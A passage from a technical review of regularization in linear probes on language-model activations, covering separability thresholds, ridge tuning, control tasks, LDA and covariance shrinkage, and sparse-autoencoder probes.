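Cover's threshold of about two examples per dimension applies to random labels. Labels that depend on the activations are easier to separate, so the unpenalized fit needs more data before a solution exists. Candès and Sur (2018), in *The Phase Transition for the Existence of the Maximum Likelihood Estimate*, calculated how much more for Gaussian activations whose labels follow a logistic model. For large n and d, a solution almost always exists when d/n is below a threshold h, and almost never when d/n is above it. For balanced classes,

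h = the minimum over t of E[(tV − Z)₊²]

Here Z is a standard Gaussian variable, V is the correct score (scaled to variance 1) times the label y, and the subscript + replaces negative values with zero. If the labels are unrelated to the activations, V is symmetric around zero, the best t is 0, and h is 1/2, which agrees with Cover's result. As the signal gets stronger, h falls towards zero.

Suppose the correct log-odds have a variance of 5. The labels are then so noisy that no probe, even one with the correct weights, could exceed about 79% accuracy on new data. Solving the formula numerically gives h ≈ 0.325, or about 12,600 examples at d = 4,096. A probe trained on 12,000 examples could therefore still classify its training data perfectly.

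Unequal classes also raise the number of examples needed. If 90% of the labels are positive and the activations carry no signal, h is 0.255, so the probe needs about 16,000 examples. In Candès and Sur's simulations of this case with 4,000 examples, a solution existed in every run with d/n below 0.24 and in no run with d/n above 0.28. They used a linear program to check whether each dataset was separable. A researcher can run the same check before using an unpenalized probe.

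### Inflated weights when a solution exists

Even when the fitted weights are finite, they can be badly wrong. Sur and Candès (2018), in *A Modern Maximum-Likelihood Theory for High-dimensional Logistic Regression*, simulated 4,000 examples with 800 coordinates and a log-odds variance of 5. The fitted weights were centred on 1.499 times the correct ones. The standard deviation of a weight whose correct value was zero was about 4.75, whereas the textbook formula gave 2.66. Even with ten examples per coordinate, a common rule of thumb for a safe sample, the weights were inflated by a factor of 1.168.

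Logistic weights are biased away from zero, whereas least-squares weights are noisy but centred on the right values. The logistic fit partly adapts to noise in the training labels, which makes the classes look further apart than they are and so makes the weights larger. When the log-odds grow by half, a correct probability of 0.88 becomes about 0.95. A conventional significance test at the 5% level flagged an irrelevant weight as significant 10.8% of the time.

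Multiplying every weight by 1.499 leaves the direction unchanged, so the error in direction comes from the noise. For uncorrelated coordinates of equal variance, Sur and Candès's formulas imply a cosine between fitted and correct weights of about 0.85 with five examples per coordinate and 0.93 with ten. Sur and Candès also correct for the inflation using an estimate of the signal strength. *Jeffreys-prior penalty for high-dimensional logistic regression* (2023) notes that such corrections do not apply on the separable side of the threshold, where many probes are.

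### RAPTOR and the choice of penalty

Gao, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *RAPTOR*, measured how often separation happens in language models. They tested 28 layers on each of six datasets, with labels such as sentiment, sarcasm and factual truth. A linear classifier with a very weak penalty made no training errors in 152 of the 168 cases, or 90.5%. Some of the fits stopped before converging, so the paper treats the test as a diagnostic. The true count may be higher, because a fit that stops early can miss a separating boundary, while any fit with no training errors shows that one exists.

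The Ridge-Adaptive Logistic Probes method is ordinary logistic regression with a ridge penalty tuned separately for each combination of model, layer and concept. It splits the examples into 64% for training, 16% for validation and 20% for testing. After scaling each coordinate to variance 1 on the training set, it fits the probe at 100 values of the penalty λ, from 10,000/n down to 0.01/n, where n is the number of training examples. It keeps the value with the highest validation accuracy and breaks ties in favour of the stronger penalty.

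They then multiply λ by 0.8, the training set's share of the combined training and validation data, and refit the probe on both sets. Because the loss is an average over n examples, the penalty's weight relative to the summed loss is proportional to nλ, and the rescaling keeps nλ the same. Finally, they divide each weight by its coordinate's original standard deviation to convert the direction back to the model's own coordinates.

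Gao and colleagues ran the comparison on six models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. The alternatives included logistic regression with λ fixed at 1/n; a difference-of-means probe; Gaussian Concept Subspace (GCS), which averages over many estimated directions; and xRFM, a more complex nonlinear method. To measure stability, they dropped a random 20% of the training and validation data 20 times and averaged the absolute cosines between the resulting directions.

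| Method | Accuracy at best layer | Accuracy, all layers | Direction stability |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAPTOR | 86.6% | 81.9% | 0.90 |
| xRFM | 86.4% | 81.9% | 0.70 |
| GCS | 84.9% | 78.5% | 0.95 |
| Logistic, fixed λ | 83.6% | 78.3% | 0.81 |
| Difference of means | 82.7% | 74.7% | 0.99 |

Accuracies are means over all models and datasets, and stability is the median over 18 combinations of model and dataset, after averaging over layers. Any two of the reduced datasets share about 80% of their examples, so directions from fresh samples would probably agree less. The xRFM figure is not directly comparable with the others because its directions stayed in the scaled coordinates. The difference-of-means probe was the most stable and the least accurate, so stability alone is a poor reason to prefer a method.

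Tuning λ can reverse the ranking of models. On HateXplain, a dataset of hate speech, tuned penalties gave best-layer accuracies of 74.1%, 75.2% and 75.9% for the 3-, 7- and 32-billion-parameter Qwen models. With the fixed penalty the accuracies were 71.3%, 69.1% and 68.3%, which could have suggested that larger models represent hate speech less clearly. The likely cause is that activations widen from 2,048 to 5,120 coordinates across these models while the number of labelled examples stays the same.

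RAPTOR's advantage over xRFM also depends on how the data are split. On CounterFact, a dataset of true and false factual statements, RAPTOR's best-layer accuracy was 1.94 percentage points higher when Gao and colleagues split the statements at random. When they kept all statements about a subject in the same set, the difference fell to 0.01 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.59 to 0.61. Both methods became more accurate under the grouped split, although removing leakage between sets normally lowers accuracy. Perhaps the random split often put a true statement in the training set and a false one about the same subject in the test set, so a probe that memorized the subject would misclassify the test statement.

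### Control tasks as a measure of memorization

Held-out accuracy reveals when a probe has only fitted labels chosen at random for each example, but not when it has memorized something that recurs in the test set, such as words. A part-of-speech probe could learn that "table" is usually a noun by recognizing the word, without relying on any representation of grammar in the model.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, introduced a way to measure how much a probe memorizes words. They assigned each distinct word a random tag, which it kept in every context. A probe can predict these tags in new sentences only by identifying the word and remembering its tag. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this control task. If they had drawn a new random label for every occurrence, no probe could have beaten chance on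 held-out text, and the control would not have measured memorization.

The experiments compared linear probes with small neural networks called multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) on the first layer of ELMo, a recurrent language model, using 39,832 training sentences. The table shows part-of-speech results for the linear probe and an MLP with one hidden layer.

| Probe | Constraint | Real accuracy | Control accuracy | Selectivity |
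|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | None | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Linear | Dropout of 0.4 | 97.1 | 67.3 | 29.8 |
| Linear | Rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| MLP | None | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| MLP | Dropout of 0.4 | 97.5 | 93.4 | 4.1 |
| MLP | 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The real accuracies are almost identical, so they don't show that the MLP can memorize far more. Limiting the rank or the hidden layer to 10 dimensions lowered real accuracy by at most 0.2 points and raised selectivity substantially. This makes sense if grammatical categories occupy a few directions, while thousands of arbitrary word labels require many more. Dropout, which randomly sets some inputs to zero during training, helped the linear probe but not the MLP.

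Training on fewer sentences also raised part-of-speech selectivity, because a general rule takes fewer examples to learn than a long list of words. Smaller training sets greatly reduced real accuracy on the harder task of identifying the word that each word depends on grammatically. Weight decay, which works much like a ridge penalty, was more useful for this task. At a strength of 0.1, it raised the MLP's selectivity from −0.7 to 6.2, while real accuracy fell from 92.3 to 90.5. No method worked over a broad range of settings, and regularizing just enough to close the gap between training and test accuracy did not ensure selectivity.

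The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6), but less selective (26.0 against 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the probe may be more accurate on the first layer because individual words are easier to identify there.

Later work questioned selectivity as a measure. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objected that the best possible model for a control task is a pure memorizer, which makes the task unlike natural language, where a word such as "love" can be a noun or a verb. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probe that prompts the language model itself. This probe was the least selective in the comparison, reaching 74.48% on a control task, although the paper's other experiments pointed the opposite way. The paper questioned the assumption that a random labelling cannot already be recoverable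 from the representation. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposed scoring a probe by the number of bits needed to transmit the labels given the activations. This score reflects the effort of learning the task as well as the final accuracy, and does not require tuning the probe for selectivity.

### Random labels and random networks in recent work

Control tasks are still used, and Barez and colleagues present selectivity as a standard baseline. Recent studies adapt the random labels to the shortcuts a probe might use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) fitted probes to predict which activations from a model's written-out reasoning would lead to a correct answer when patched into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning led to correct answers more often, so a probe could score well by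 detecting position alone.

The paper therefore used two controls. In one, all activations at a position received the same random label, which measures how well a probe can exploit position. In the other, the real labels were shuffled among activations at the same position, which preserves each position's success rate but breaks any other link between labels and activations. Each control probe used the penalty chosen for the matching real probe, so a difference in regularization could not explain a gap in performance between them. The paper measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a random success above a random failure. Real probes beat the shuffled control in all 50 cases, by an average of 0.284 on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and 0.263 on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model.

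A random-network baseline keeps the real labels and randomizes the model instead. Hewitt and Liang included one in 2019: a linear probe on an untrained network reached 96.3% on part-of-speech tagging, compared with 96.6% on ELMo's second layer. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* turns the comparison into a hypothesis test. The researcher fits the same kind of probe to B randomized copies of the network, counts the k copies that score at least as well as the trained one, and calculates

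p = (1 + k)/(B + 1)

With 20 randomized copies of the network, the smallest possible p-value is 0.048. The paper used 100 copies for each of three tasks. For film-review sentiment, with 1,000 sentences, probes on every layer of the trained BERT model easily beat random guessing, but none differed significantly from probes on the randomized networks. For part-of-speech tags, only probes on the middle layers differed significantly.

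The other layers may still contain the information despite these results, because much of it is already in the token embeddings, the vectors that represent each token at the input, and survives a pass through random layers. The test measures what training adds beyond that. In the experiment on the latitude and longitude of places, the researchers kept Pythia-160M's trained embeddings and randomized only the layers above them. The embeddings alone gave an R² of about 0.45, which fell to about 0.38 after the random layers. The trained model's final layers did significantly better than the random ones, so training had added to the geographic information that a linear probe could read.

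The paper also lists baselines that take less compute and do not require a new network, including shuffled labels and random rotations of the activations. A rotation is uninformative for a linear probe with a ridge penalty, unless the researcher also rescales each coordinate. Without rescaling, the rotated weights have the same length and give the same scores, so the probe's accuracy cannot change.

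## Ridge penalties, covariance shrinkage and difference-of-means probes

A ridge penalty suppresses the peak in a least-squares probe's error near n = d and gives a logistic probe a solution when the classes are separable. Papers usually present least squares, linear discriminant analysis and the difference of means as separate methods. For two classes, all three give the direction of some ridge probe, and only the strength of the penalty differs.

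### How the penalty acts on each direction

As before, let X hold the centred activations and y the centred labels. A ridge probe minimizes

‖y − Xw‖²/(2n) + (λ/2)‖w‖²

Setting the gradient to zero gives

ŵ = (Σ̂ + λI)⁻¹ĉ

where Σ̂ = XᵀX/n is the sample covariance of the activations and ĉ = Xᵀy/n is their sample covariance with the label. No eigenvalue of Σ̂ + λI is below λ, so a unique solution exists even when there are fewer examples than coordinates.

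Take a principal direction along which the sample activations have variance s, and let c be the component of ĉ along it. The least-squares weight along this direction is c/s and the ridge weight is c/(s + λ), so the penalty multiplies the least-squares weight by

s/(s + λ)

Now let ω be the correct weight along the direction. For given activations, the ridge weight has

squared bias = (λ/(s + λ))² ω²

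variance = σ²s/(n(s + λ)²)

*Optimal ridge regularization revisited* (Timmermans and Alvarez, 2026) gives the matching terms for prediction error, which have an extra factor of s. The table shows the effect at λ = 0.01, with σ² = 1 and 100,000 examples.

| Variance s | Multiplier | Squared bias, as a share of ω² | Standard deviation, least squares | Standard deviation, ridge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
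| 1 | 0.99 | 0.0001 | 0.003 | 0.003 |
| 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.032 | 0.016 |
| 0.0001 | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.316 | 0.003 |

In the last row, the penalty reduces the noise a hundredfold but also removes nearly all of the correct weight. This helps if the correct weight is below about 0.32, but hurts if the concept depends strongly on this direction.

### The path from least squares to the difference of means

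As λ approaches zero, the ridge probe approaches the least-squares probe, or the minimum-norm one if n is below d. As λ grows, Σ̂ becomes negligible next to λI. The weights then shrink towards zero, but their direction approaches that of ĉ. If the labels are 0 and 1, a share p of the examples is positive, and the class means are μ₀ and μ₁, then

ĉ = p(1 − p)(μ₁ − μ₀)

The limit is therefore exactly the difference-of-means probe, regardless of class balance. This is the most heavily regularized probe on the path, although papers often call it unregularized because it has no setting to tune.

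As the penalty grows, the direction of a logistic probe also approaches the difference of means. A logistic probe stopped very early is close to the difference of means too. With a very weak penalty, the ridge and logistic probes differ, and on separable classes the logistic probe approaches the maximum-margin separator.

*Regularization in High-Dimensional Regression and Classification via Random Matrix Theory* (2020) analyses a family of estimators that includes ridge and the weights after any step of gradient descent. It shows that, under its assumptions about the weights, no method of shrinking the data's singular values predicts better than ridge with the ideal λ.

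### Choosing λ

For a single direction, the sum of squared bias and variance is smallest at λ = σ²/(nω²). The variance s cancels out. If the squared weight is spread evenly over all d directions, each has ω² = ‖w‖²/d, and one value of λ suits them all:

λ = σ²d/(n‖w‖²)

Dobriban and Wager (2015), in *High-Dimensional Asymptotics of Prediction*, proved that this value gives the best predictions for large n and d when the weights are random with equal variance in every direction, whatever the covariance of the activations. With the same λ, the ridge solution is also the most probable weight vector given the data if each weight has a Gaussian prior with mean zero and variance ‖w‖²/d and the label noise is Gaussian.

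The next table applies their error formula with σ² = 1, ‖w‖² = 1 and activations that have variance 1 in every direction. Always guessing the average label would give an excess error of 1.

| Examples, at d = 4,096 | Best λ | Excess error, no penalty | Excess error, best λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 4.00 | 1.08 | 0.88 |
| 2,048 | 2.00 | 1.50 | 0.78 |
| 4,000 | 1.02 | 42 | 0.62 |
| 4,200 | 0.98 | 40 | 0.61 |
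| 10,000 | 0.41 | 0.69 | 0.36 |
| 100,000 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

With equal variances and the best penalty, the peak in error near n = d disappears, and more data always helps. *Optimal Regularization Can Mitigate Double Descent* (2020) reports that in simulations with unequal variances, the error also fell steadily with sample size at the best penalty, but not at weaker ones. The best nλ is the same at every sample size when the variances are equal, but it changed with n in these simulations. Keeping nλ fixed is therefore a reasonable first guess when the sample grows, but λ still needs retuning.

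The formula can be well off when a concept is concentrated in a few directions. Timmermans and Alvarez show that the best λ for prediction then satisfies

λ Σ s²ω²/(s + λ)³ = (σ²/n) Σ s²/(s + λ)³

where both sums run over the principal directions. Consider the earlier example in which 100 directions have variance 1, the other 3,996 have variance 0.001, and the concept lies entirely in the first group. With 100,000 examples, this equation gives λ ≈ 0.014, while the even-spread formula gives 0.041 and roughly doubles the excess error. Timmermans and Alvarez solve the equation by repeated substitution, using estimates of the weights and noise from one or two preliminary ridge fits. On synthetic data, the resulting predictions were close to the best possible.

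Wu and Xu (2020), in *On the Optimal Weighted ℓ2 Regularization in Overparameterized Linear Regression*, proved that the best λ can be negative when d exceeds n and the signal is strong and lies mainly along high-variance directions. The minimum-norm fit already shrinks the weights in that case, and a negative λ partly cancels the shrinkage. When n exceeds d, the best λ is never negative.

Researchers usually choose λ by cross-validation, because they know neither the noise nor the correct weights. *Represented but misread* (2026) is typical of careful practice. It tests whether a model's activations carry information about who wrote a text. Each probe is a penalized logistic regression, fitted to activations that have been standardized and rotated to their principal components. An inner cross-validation sets the penalty, and an outer one, which holds out whole groups of sources, measures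 performance.

The standardization and rotation used the whole training fold, including the inner validation examples. For short chats, repeating both steps inside every inner split changed the separation between the classes by an average of only −0.03 standard deviations, with individual changes ranging from −0.20 to 0.12.

Penalties are hard to compare across papers because their scales differ. The scikit-learn library multiplies the summed loss by a setting C, so λ = 1/(nC) in the notation used here. The default C = 1 gives λ = 0.0002 with 5,000 examples and 0.000001 with a million.

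### Standardizing and whitening

Many researchers divide each coordinate by its standard deviation q before fitting a probe. A weight w on the original coordinate becomes qw on the scaled one, so the penalty on that coordinate becomes (λ/2)q²w². This penalizes high-variance coordinates more, and low-variance coordinates less, than an ordinary ridge penalty does. At large λ, the probe's direction approaches the difference of means with each coordinate divided by its variance, instead of the plain difference of means.

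Wu and Xu studied penalties that weight directions unequally. They found that in many settings the best penalty on a direction is inversely proportional to the expected squared weight there. By this rule, standardizing the activations suits a concept whose weights tend to be small on high-variance coordinates and large on low-variance ones. Standardizing also makes λ comparable between layers, whatever the concept. Without it, a layer whose activations are ten times larger needs a λ a hundred times larger for an equivalent fit.

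Whitening rescales every principal direction to variance 1. A ridge penalty then multiplies all the least-squares weights by the same factor, 1/(1 + λ), so it no longer changes the probe's direction. The noisy low-variance directions keep their full influence on the probe's direction.

Lee, Seo and Lim (2026), in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, found that whitening activations worsened probes that detect hallucinated answers. Their penalized logistic probes had a mean AUROC of 0.952 on standardized activations, but only 0.790 when the activations were whitened first.

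### The best λ for the direction

The λ that gives the best predictions need not give the best direction. The table returns to the example with 100 high-variance directions.

| λ | Excess squared error | Correlation with the correct scores | Cosine with the correct weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.043 | 0.98 | 0.15 |
| 0.014 | 0.001 | over 0.999 | 0.92 |
| 0.1 | 0.009 | over 0.999 | 0.997 |
| 1 | 0.25 | over 0.999 | 0.999 |

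The squared error is lowest at λ = 0.014, but the direction keeps improving as λ increases further. A stronger penalty removes more noise from the low-variance directions, and it shrinks the 100 useful weights equally, which doesn't change their direction. The squared error rises because of the scale of the scores, which doesn't affect their ranking. AUROC would barely differ between the last three rows, so a researcher who tunes λ on AUROC could easily choose a worse direction.

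The opposite happens when a concept lies partly along low-variance directions. Suppose two coordinates have variances of 1 and 0.01 and the correct weights are (1, 1). At λ = 0.01, ridge regression gives weights of (0.99, 0.5) even with unlimited data. This direction is 18 degrees from the correct one, but the excess squared error is 0.0026, which would be hard to detect with cross-validation.

Dobriban and Wager proved a general limit on how accurate the predictions and the estimated weights can both be. When n = d and the noise variance is 1, the test error multiplied by the expected squared error of the weights is at least the expected value of ‖w‖². If that value is 1 and the test error is 1.25, the expected squared error of the weights is at least 0.8. Prediction is easiest when most of the input variance lies in a few directions, but the data then contain little information about the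 weights along the others.

### Linear discriminant analysis and covariance shrinkage

Linear discriminant analysis (LDA) assumes that the activations in each class follow a Gaussian distribution, with a different mean for each class but the same covariance W. The log-odds are then a linear function of the activation, with weights

w = W⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀)

LDA multiplies the difference of means by the inverse covariance, which corrects for correlated noise. Suppose the class means differ by 1 in the first coordinate and are equal in the second. Within each class, both coordinates have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.9. The difference-of-means probe uses only the first coordinate and has an AUROC of 0.76. LDA subtracts 0.9 times the second coordinate from the first, which cancels most of the shared noise and raises the AUROC to 0.95.

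For two classes, LDA lies on the ridge path. Write δ for the difference between the sample means and Ŵ for the sample covariance within the classes. The total covariance is Σ̂ = Ŵ + p(1 − p)δδᵀ, and substituting this into the ridge equation gives

(Ŵ + λI)ŵ = p(1 − p)(1 − δ·ŵ)δ

The right-hand side is a multiple of δ, so the ridge weights point along (Ŵ + λI)⁻¹δ. This is the LDA direction computed with λ added to every eigenvalue of the covariance, so least squares with no penalty gives the same direction as ordinary LDA.

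That addition matters because inverting the sample covariance can amplify sampling error. Even if every true eigenvalue is 1, the sample eigenvalues spread out between about (1 − √(d/n))² and (1 + √(d/n))². With 5,000 examples at d = 4,096, they range from 0.009 to 3.6. LDA then multiplies the mean difference, including its sampling error, by about 110 along the direction with the smallest eigenvalue. With fewer examples than dimensions, some eigenvalues are zero and no inverse exists.

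Covariance shrinkage replaces Ŵ with

(1 − α)Ŵ + αmI

where m is the average eigenvalue and α is between 0 and 1. The resulting direction is that of a ridge probe with λ = αm/(1 − α). The Ledoit–Wolf method calculates α from the data, without cross-validation, as the estimated sampling variance of Ŵ divided by its squared distance from mI, with a maximum of 1. If the true eigenvalues have a mean of 1 and a variance of 10, at d = 4,096, α is about 0.076 with 5,000 examples and 0.004 with 100,000. The method minimizes the error of the covariance matrix, so its α is not necessarily the best one for classification or for the direction.

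The error added by estimating the covariance also depends on all of its eigenvalues, not just the ratio of the largest to the smallest. Dobriban and Wager compared two covariance structures with similar ratios, and set the class means so that an ideal classifier would have a 1% error rate on both. Regularized discriminant analysis did far worse on one than on the other. They also proved that its error depends on the estimated weights only through their covariance-weighted cosine with the correct weights, which is the measure Ying and colleagues used to compare truth probes.

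### Poor covariance estimates and apparent non-linearity

A small neural network can beat a linear probe just because the linear probe is poorly regularized, so the result doesn't by itself show that the model represents the concept non-linearly. Lee and colleagues make this argument about hallucination detection, where papers have proposed increasingly complex probes.

One study compared probes on Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, using three datasets of paired factual and hallucinated answers. The mean AUROC was 0.834 for the difference-of-means probe, 0.920 for LDA with Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage, and 0.952 for logistic regression with a strong penalty (C = 0.001). A neural network with 256 hidden units also averaged 0.952, and its AUROC never differed from that of the logistic probe by more than 0.002.

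Shrinkage LDA closed 73% of the gap between the difference-of-means probe and the logistic probe. Lee and colleagues conclude that the gap mostly reflects the difficulty of estimating a covariance in high dimensions. The difference-of-means probe ignores the covariance altogether, though, so the 73% measures how much a stabilized covariance estimate helps. To measure the harm done by a noisy estimate, they would also have needed to test LDA without shrinkage.

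Their results on instruction-tuned models are more direct evidence. With C = 1, the logistic probe scored 0.935, below a neural network's 0.950. Stronger regularization (C = 0.001) raised the logistic probe's score to 0.957, which eliminated the apparent gain from non-linearity.

Lee and colleagues also report that detection fell to chance, 0.499, after they projected the difference of means out of the activations. This would happen with a linear probe for any concept, because both classes have the same mean in the training data after the projection. ĉ is therefore zero, and the best weights are zero for both least squares and logistic regression.

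In *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, M. R. Bhandari and colleagues (2026) tested the covariance explanation with far more data. They had three models of 2 to 3 billion parameters answer trivia questions, and appended the word "True" or "False" to each answer. The probe had to predict whether that word correctly described the answer. They balanced the four combinations of answer correctness and appended word, so neither was informative alone.

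For two of the models, they fitted LDA to 20,000 examples and then to the full 1.22 million. The larger sample raised the AUROC from 0.557 to 0.610 for Llama-3.2-3B and from 0.599 to 0.632 for Qwen2.5-3B. These gains closed 41% and 25%, respectively, of the gap to a neural network with three hidden layers.

At 20,000 examples, Llama had only 6.5 examples per dimension. If the true covariance eigenvalues were all 1, the sample eigenvalues would range from 0.37 to 1.94. With the full data they would range from 0.90 to 1.10, so shrinkage has almost no error to correct. The Ledoit–Wolf α was below 0.0001 at every layer, and tuning α on validation data changed test AUROC by at most 0.010. Setting α to 1, which makes this version of LDA ignore all correlations between coordinates, lowered validation AUROC from 0.61–0.77 without shrinkage to 0.52–0.65.

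The neural network still beat LDA by 0.05 to 0.10 on the same questions, which Bhandari and colleagues take as evidence that one linear direction misses part of the correctness signal. Covariance noise cannot explain that gap, but the design of the task might. A neural network can compute whether two yes-or-no facts match from separate representations of them, but a linear probe cannot. Bhandari and colleagues acknowledge that their networks may be doing this. They also applied shrinkage only to the full dataset, so we don't know whether it would have recovered the loss at 20,000 examples, where it could have helped most.

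### Difference of means against penalized logistic regression

Penalized logistic regression is usually more accurate than the difference of means when there are thousands of training examples and the test data come from the same source. Its AUROC was 0.118 higher in Lee and colleagues' study, and the difference of means was also the least accurate method in the comparison of RAPTOR with other probes.

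The advantage shrinks or reverses when there are few examples. Lee and colleagues tested partial least squares, which fits the label using a few directions (ĉ, Σ̂ĉ, and so on). Using one direction gives the difference of means, and adding more moves the probe towards ordinary least squares. With three directions, it beat their logistic probe at 200 examples or fewer but lost to it at 500 or more.

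Shifted data can also favour the difference of means because LDA relies on correlations in the training data, which may change. In the two-coordinate example above, the training correlation is 0.9. If the correlation is zero in new data, the second coordinate only adds noise, and LDA's AUROC falls from 0.95 to 0.70, while the difference-of-means probe stays at 0.76.

Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026), in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus*, compared the two kinds of probe on medical statements in four writing styles. They trained the probes on 400 exam questions in textbook style, each with one correct and one wrong answer, and used the layer where the logistic probe did best. The table gives mean AUROC over four models.

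| Writing style | Logistic, C = 1 | Difference of means |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook (as in training) | 0.776 | 0.754 |
| Patient | 0.737 | 0.723 |
| Colloquial | 0.699 | 0.690 |
| Clinical notes | 0.673 | 0.731 |

The difference of means was better on clinical notes for all four models. These notes are full of abbreviations and fragments, and differ most from the training text. On these notes, the difference of means had an average advantage of 0.070 for questions absent from the training data.

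The logistic probe's ridge penalty was more likely too weak than too strong, although Mishra and colleagues suggest that it made the probe rely too heavily on the textbook style. As λ rises to infinity, a ridge probe moves from least squares to the difference of means. With 800 training examples, C = 1 means a λ of only 0.00125. They would have to test other values of C to confirm that the penalty was too weak.

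Bhandari and colleagues found that neither probe was consistently better on shifted data. They trained on TriviaQA and tested on two other datasets, HaluEval and PopQA. Their logistic probes also used C = 1, which is almost no penalty with 643,000 or more examples. For Llama, the logistic probe was better on both new datasets, by 0.04 and 0.06. For Gemma, it was better on HaluEval by 0.05, and neither probe was significantly above chance on PopQA.

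For Qwen, the difference-of-means probe scored 0.67 on both new datasets, while the logistic probe scored 0.61 and 0.59. The difference-of-means probe had a validation AUROC of only 0.54 on TriviaQA, so a researcher choosing between the probes on validation data would have discarded it. The PopQA result is less certain than the other because models often asked for clarification on that dataset, and the automatic labels counted those replies as wrong.

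Regularization also cannot help when the direction differs between datasets. Lee and colleagues found that difference-of-means directions from different datasets had an average cosine of 0.12, compared with 0.85 for two halves of TruthfulQA split by question category. A direction from paired answers scored 0.477, no better than chance, on answers the model generated itself.

A penalty chosen on the original data can discard information that a probe needs on other data. Bhandari and colleagues projected Gemma's activations onto their leading principal directions and retrained the neural network. This projection is a harsher version of ridge that multiplies each direction by either 1 or 0. With 64 of the 2,304 directions, the network kept 85% of its above-chance AUROC on TriviaQA and 95% on HaluEval, but only 56% on PopQA. With 16 directions, it kept 72% on TriviaQA but fell to chance on PopQA.

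### Sparse features as a regularizer

A researcher can also regularize a probe by letting it use only a few features. An L1 penalty, a term added to the loss in proportion to the sum of the weights' absolute values, sets many weights to exactly zero. Unlike a ridge penalty, it depends on the choice of coordinates. Lee and colleagues used it to select 200 of roughly 4,000 activation coordinates, and a probe on those 200 scored 0.933, compared with 0.950 for a probe on all of them. But the selection was unstable, since only 4 of the top 20 coordinates were the same in every cross-validation fold.

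Individual coordinates rarely match concepts, so a sparse autoencoder may provide better features. This network learns to express each activation as a sum of a few directions, called latents, from a dictionary of thousands or more. If one of the latents matches the concept, a probe needs very few weights and its variance should be low. Otherwise, restricting the probe to a few latents adds bias.

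*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) tested this idea on 113 binary classification datasets, using activations from Gemma-2-9B. The researchers selected the 16 or 128 latents whose average activity differed most between the classes and fitted an L1-penalized logistic regression to them. The alternatives included logistic regression with a tuned ridge penalty, regression on principal components, and neural networks.

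For most tests, Kantamneni and colleagues simulated a researcher who picks whichever method does best on validation data, and measured whether adding sparse probes to the options improved test AUROC. With up to 1,024 balanced training examples, the simulated researcher chose sparse probes on 14 datasets, and adding them slightly lowered average performance. Adding them also gave no average gain with training sets as small as 2 examples, or with positive examples making up anywhere from 5% to 95% of the data. They then randomly flipped up to half of the training labels and compared a 128-latent sparse probe directly with ridge-penalized logistic regression, and the sparse probe had no average advantage.

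Low variance alone is therefore a weak argument for sparse features, because a tuned ridge penalty also provides it. Sparse features did show a narrower benefit on naturally occurring label errors. In CoLA, a dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, a majority vote of three language models disagreed with 25% of the labels in a sample of 1,000. A single latent, a 128-latent probe and ordinary logistic regression, all fitted to the original labels, were about equally accurate on the corrected labels. On the sentences whose original labels were wrong, the single latent was the most accurate and logistic regression the least. The single latent's overall accuracy was no higher, so it must have done worse on the correctly labelled sentences.

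Sparse probes often did worse than logistic regression on shifted data. One of the eight tests was to detect the phrase "living room". One latent's AUROC fell from 0.99 on the original English prompts to 0.64 on their French translations, because it did not respond to the French phrase at all.

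## Why an unregularized probe can find a direction the model does not use

A probe can predict a label almost perfectly and still point in a direction that has no effect on the model's output. Sampling noise can cause this. It can also happen with unlimited data, because the direction that best predicts the label may be one that later layers do not use.

### A faint copy of the label

Suppose a label z has variance 1 and an activation has two coordinates:

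x₁ = z + e

x₂ = 0.01z

Here e is independent noise with variance 0.25. The model's output is simply x₁, so x₂ affects nothing.

Least squares gives the weights (0, 100) and predicts z with no error, because x₂ is exactly z/100. A probe that uses only x₁ has an error of at least 0.20.

An interchange intervention tests whether a direction matters. The researcher runs the model on two inputs, a base and a source, and replaces the base activation's component along a unit vector v with the source's component:

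h_new = h_base + (v · h_source − v · h_base) v

Let z be −1 for the base and 1 for the source, with e = 0 for both. Swapping the whole activation raises the output by 2. Swapping along the least-squares direction changes x₂ from −0.01 to 0.01 but does not change the output.

Ridge regression heavily penalizes a weight of 100. In the notation of the previous section, the ridge weights satisfy w₂/w₁ = 0.01 + 0.0025/λ, so the probe turns towards x₁ as λ grows.

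| λ | Weights | Decoding error | Change in output, as a share of the full swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 100) | 0 | 0 |
| 0.0001 | (0.67, 16.7) | 0.14 | 0.2% |
| 0.001 | (0.78, 1.97) | 0.19 | 14% |
| 0.01 | (0.79, 0.21) | 0.20 | 94% |
| 0.1 | (0.74, 0.03) | 0.20 | over 99% |

Raising λ from 0.001 to 0.1 barely changes the decoding error, but it increases the effect of the swap from 14% of the possible change to nearly all of it.

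These weights are computed from exact variances and covariances, so they contain no sampling noise. They give the best linear predictor of z, but the researcher wanted to know what the model uses, which is a different estimand.

Ridge does well here only because the model uses the high-variance coordinate. If the output were 100x₂ instead, the least-squares swap would raise it by exactly 2. The ridge swap at λ = 0.01 would move x₂ by 0.49, far outside its normal range, and raise the output by 49. The activations and labels are identical in the two cases, so any decoding score would be the same in both.

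### Fitting a direction to its effect

To judge a probe's direction on a real model, researchers need an estimate of the direction the model uses. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu et al., 2023) introduced distributed alignment search (DAS), which fits directions to the results of interventions instead of to labels.

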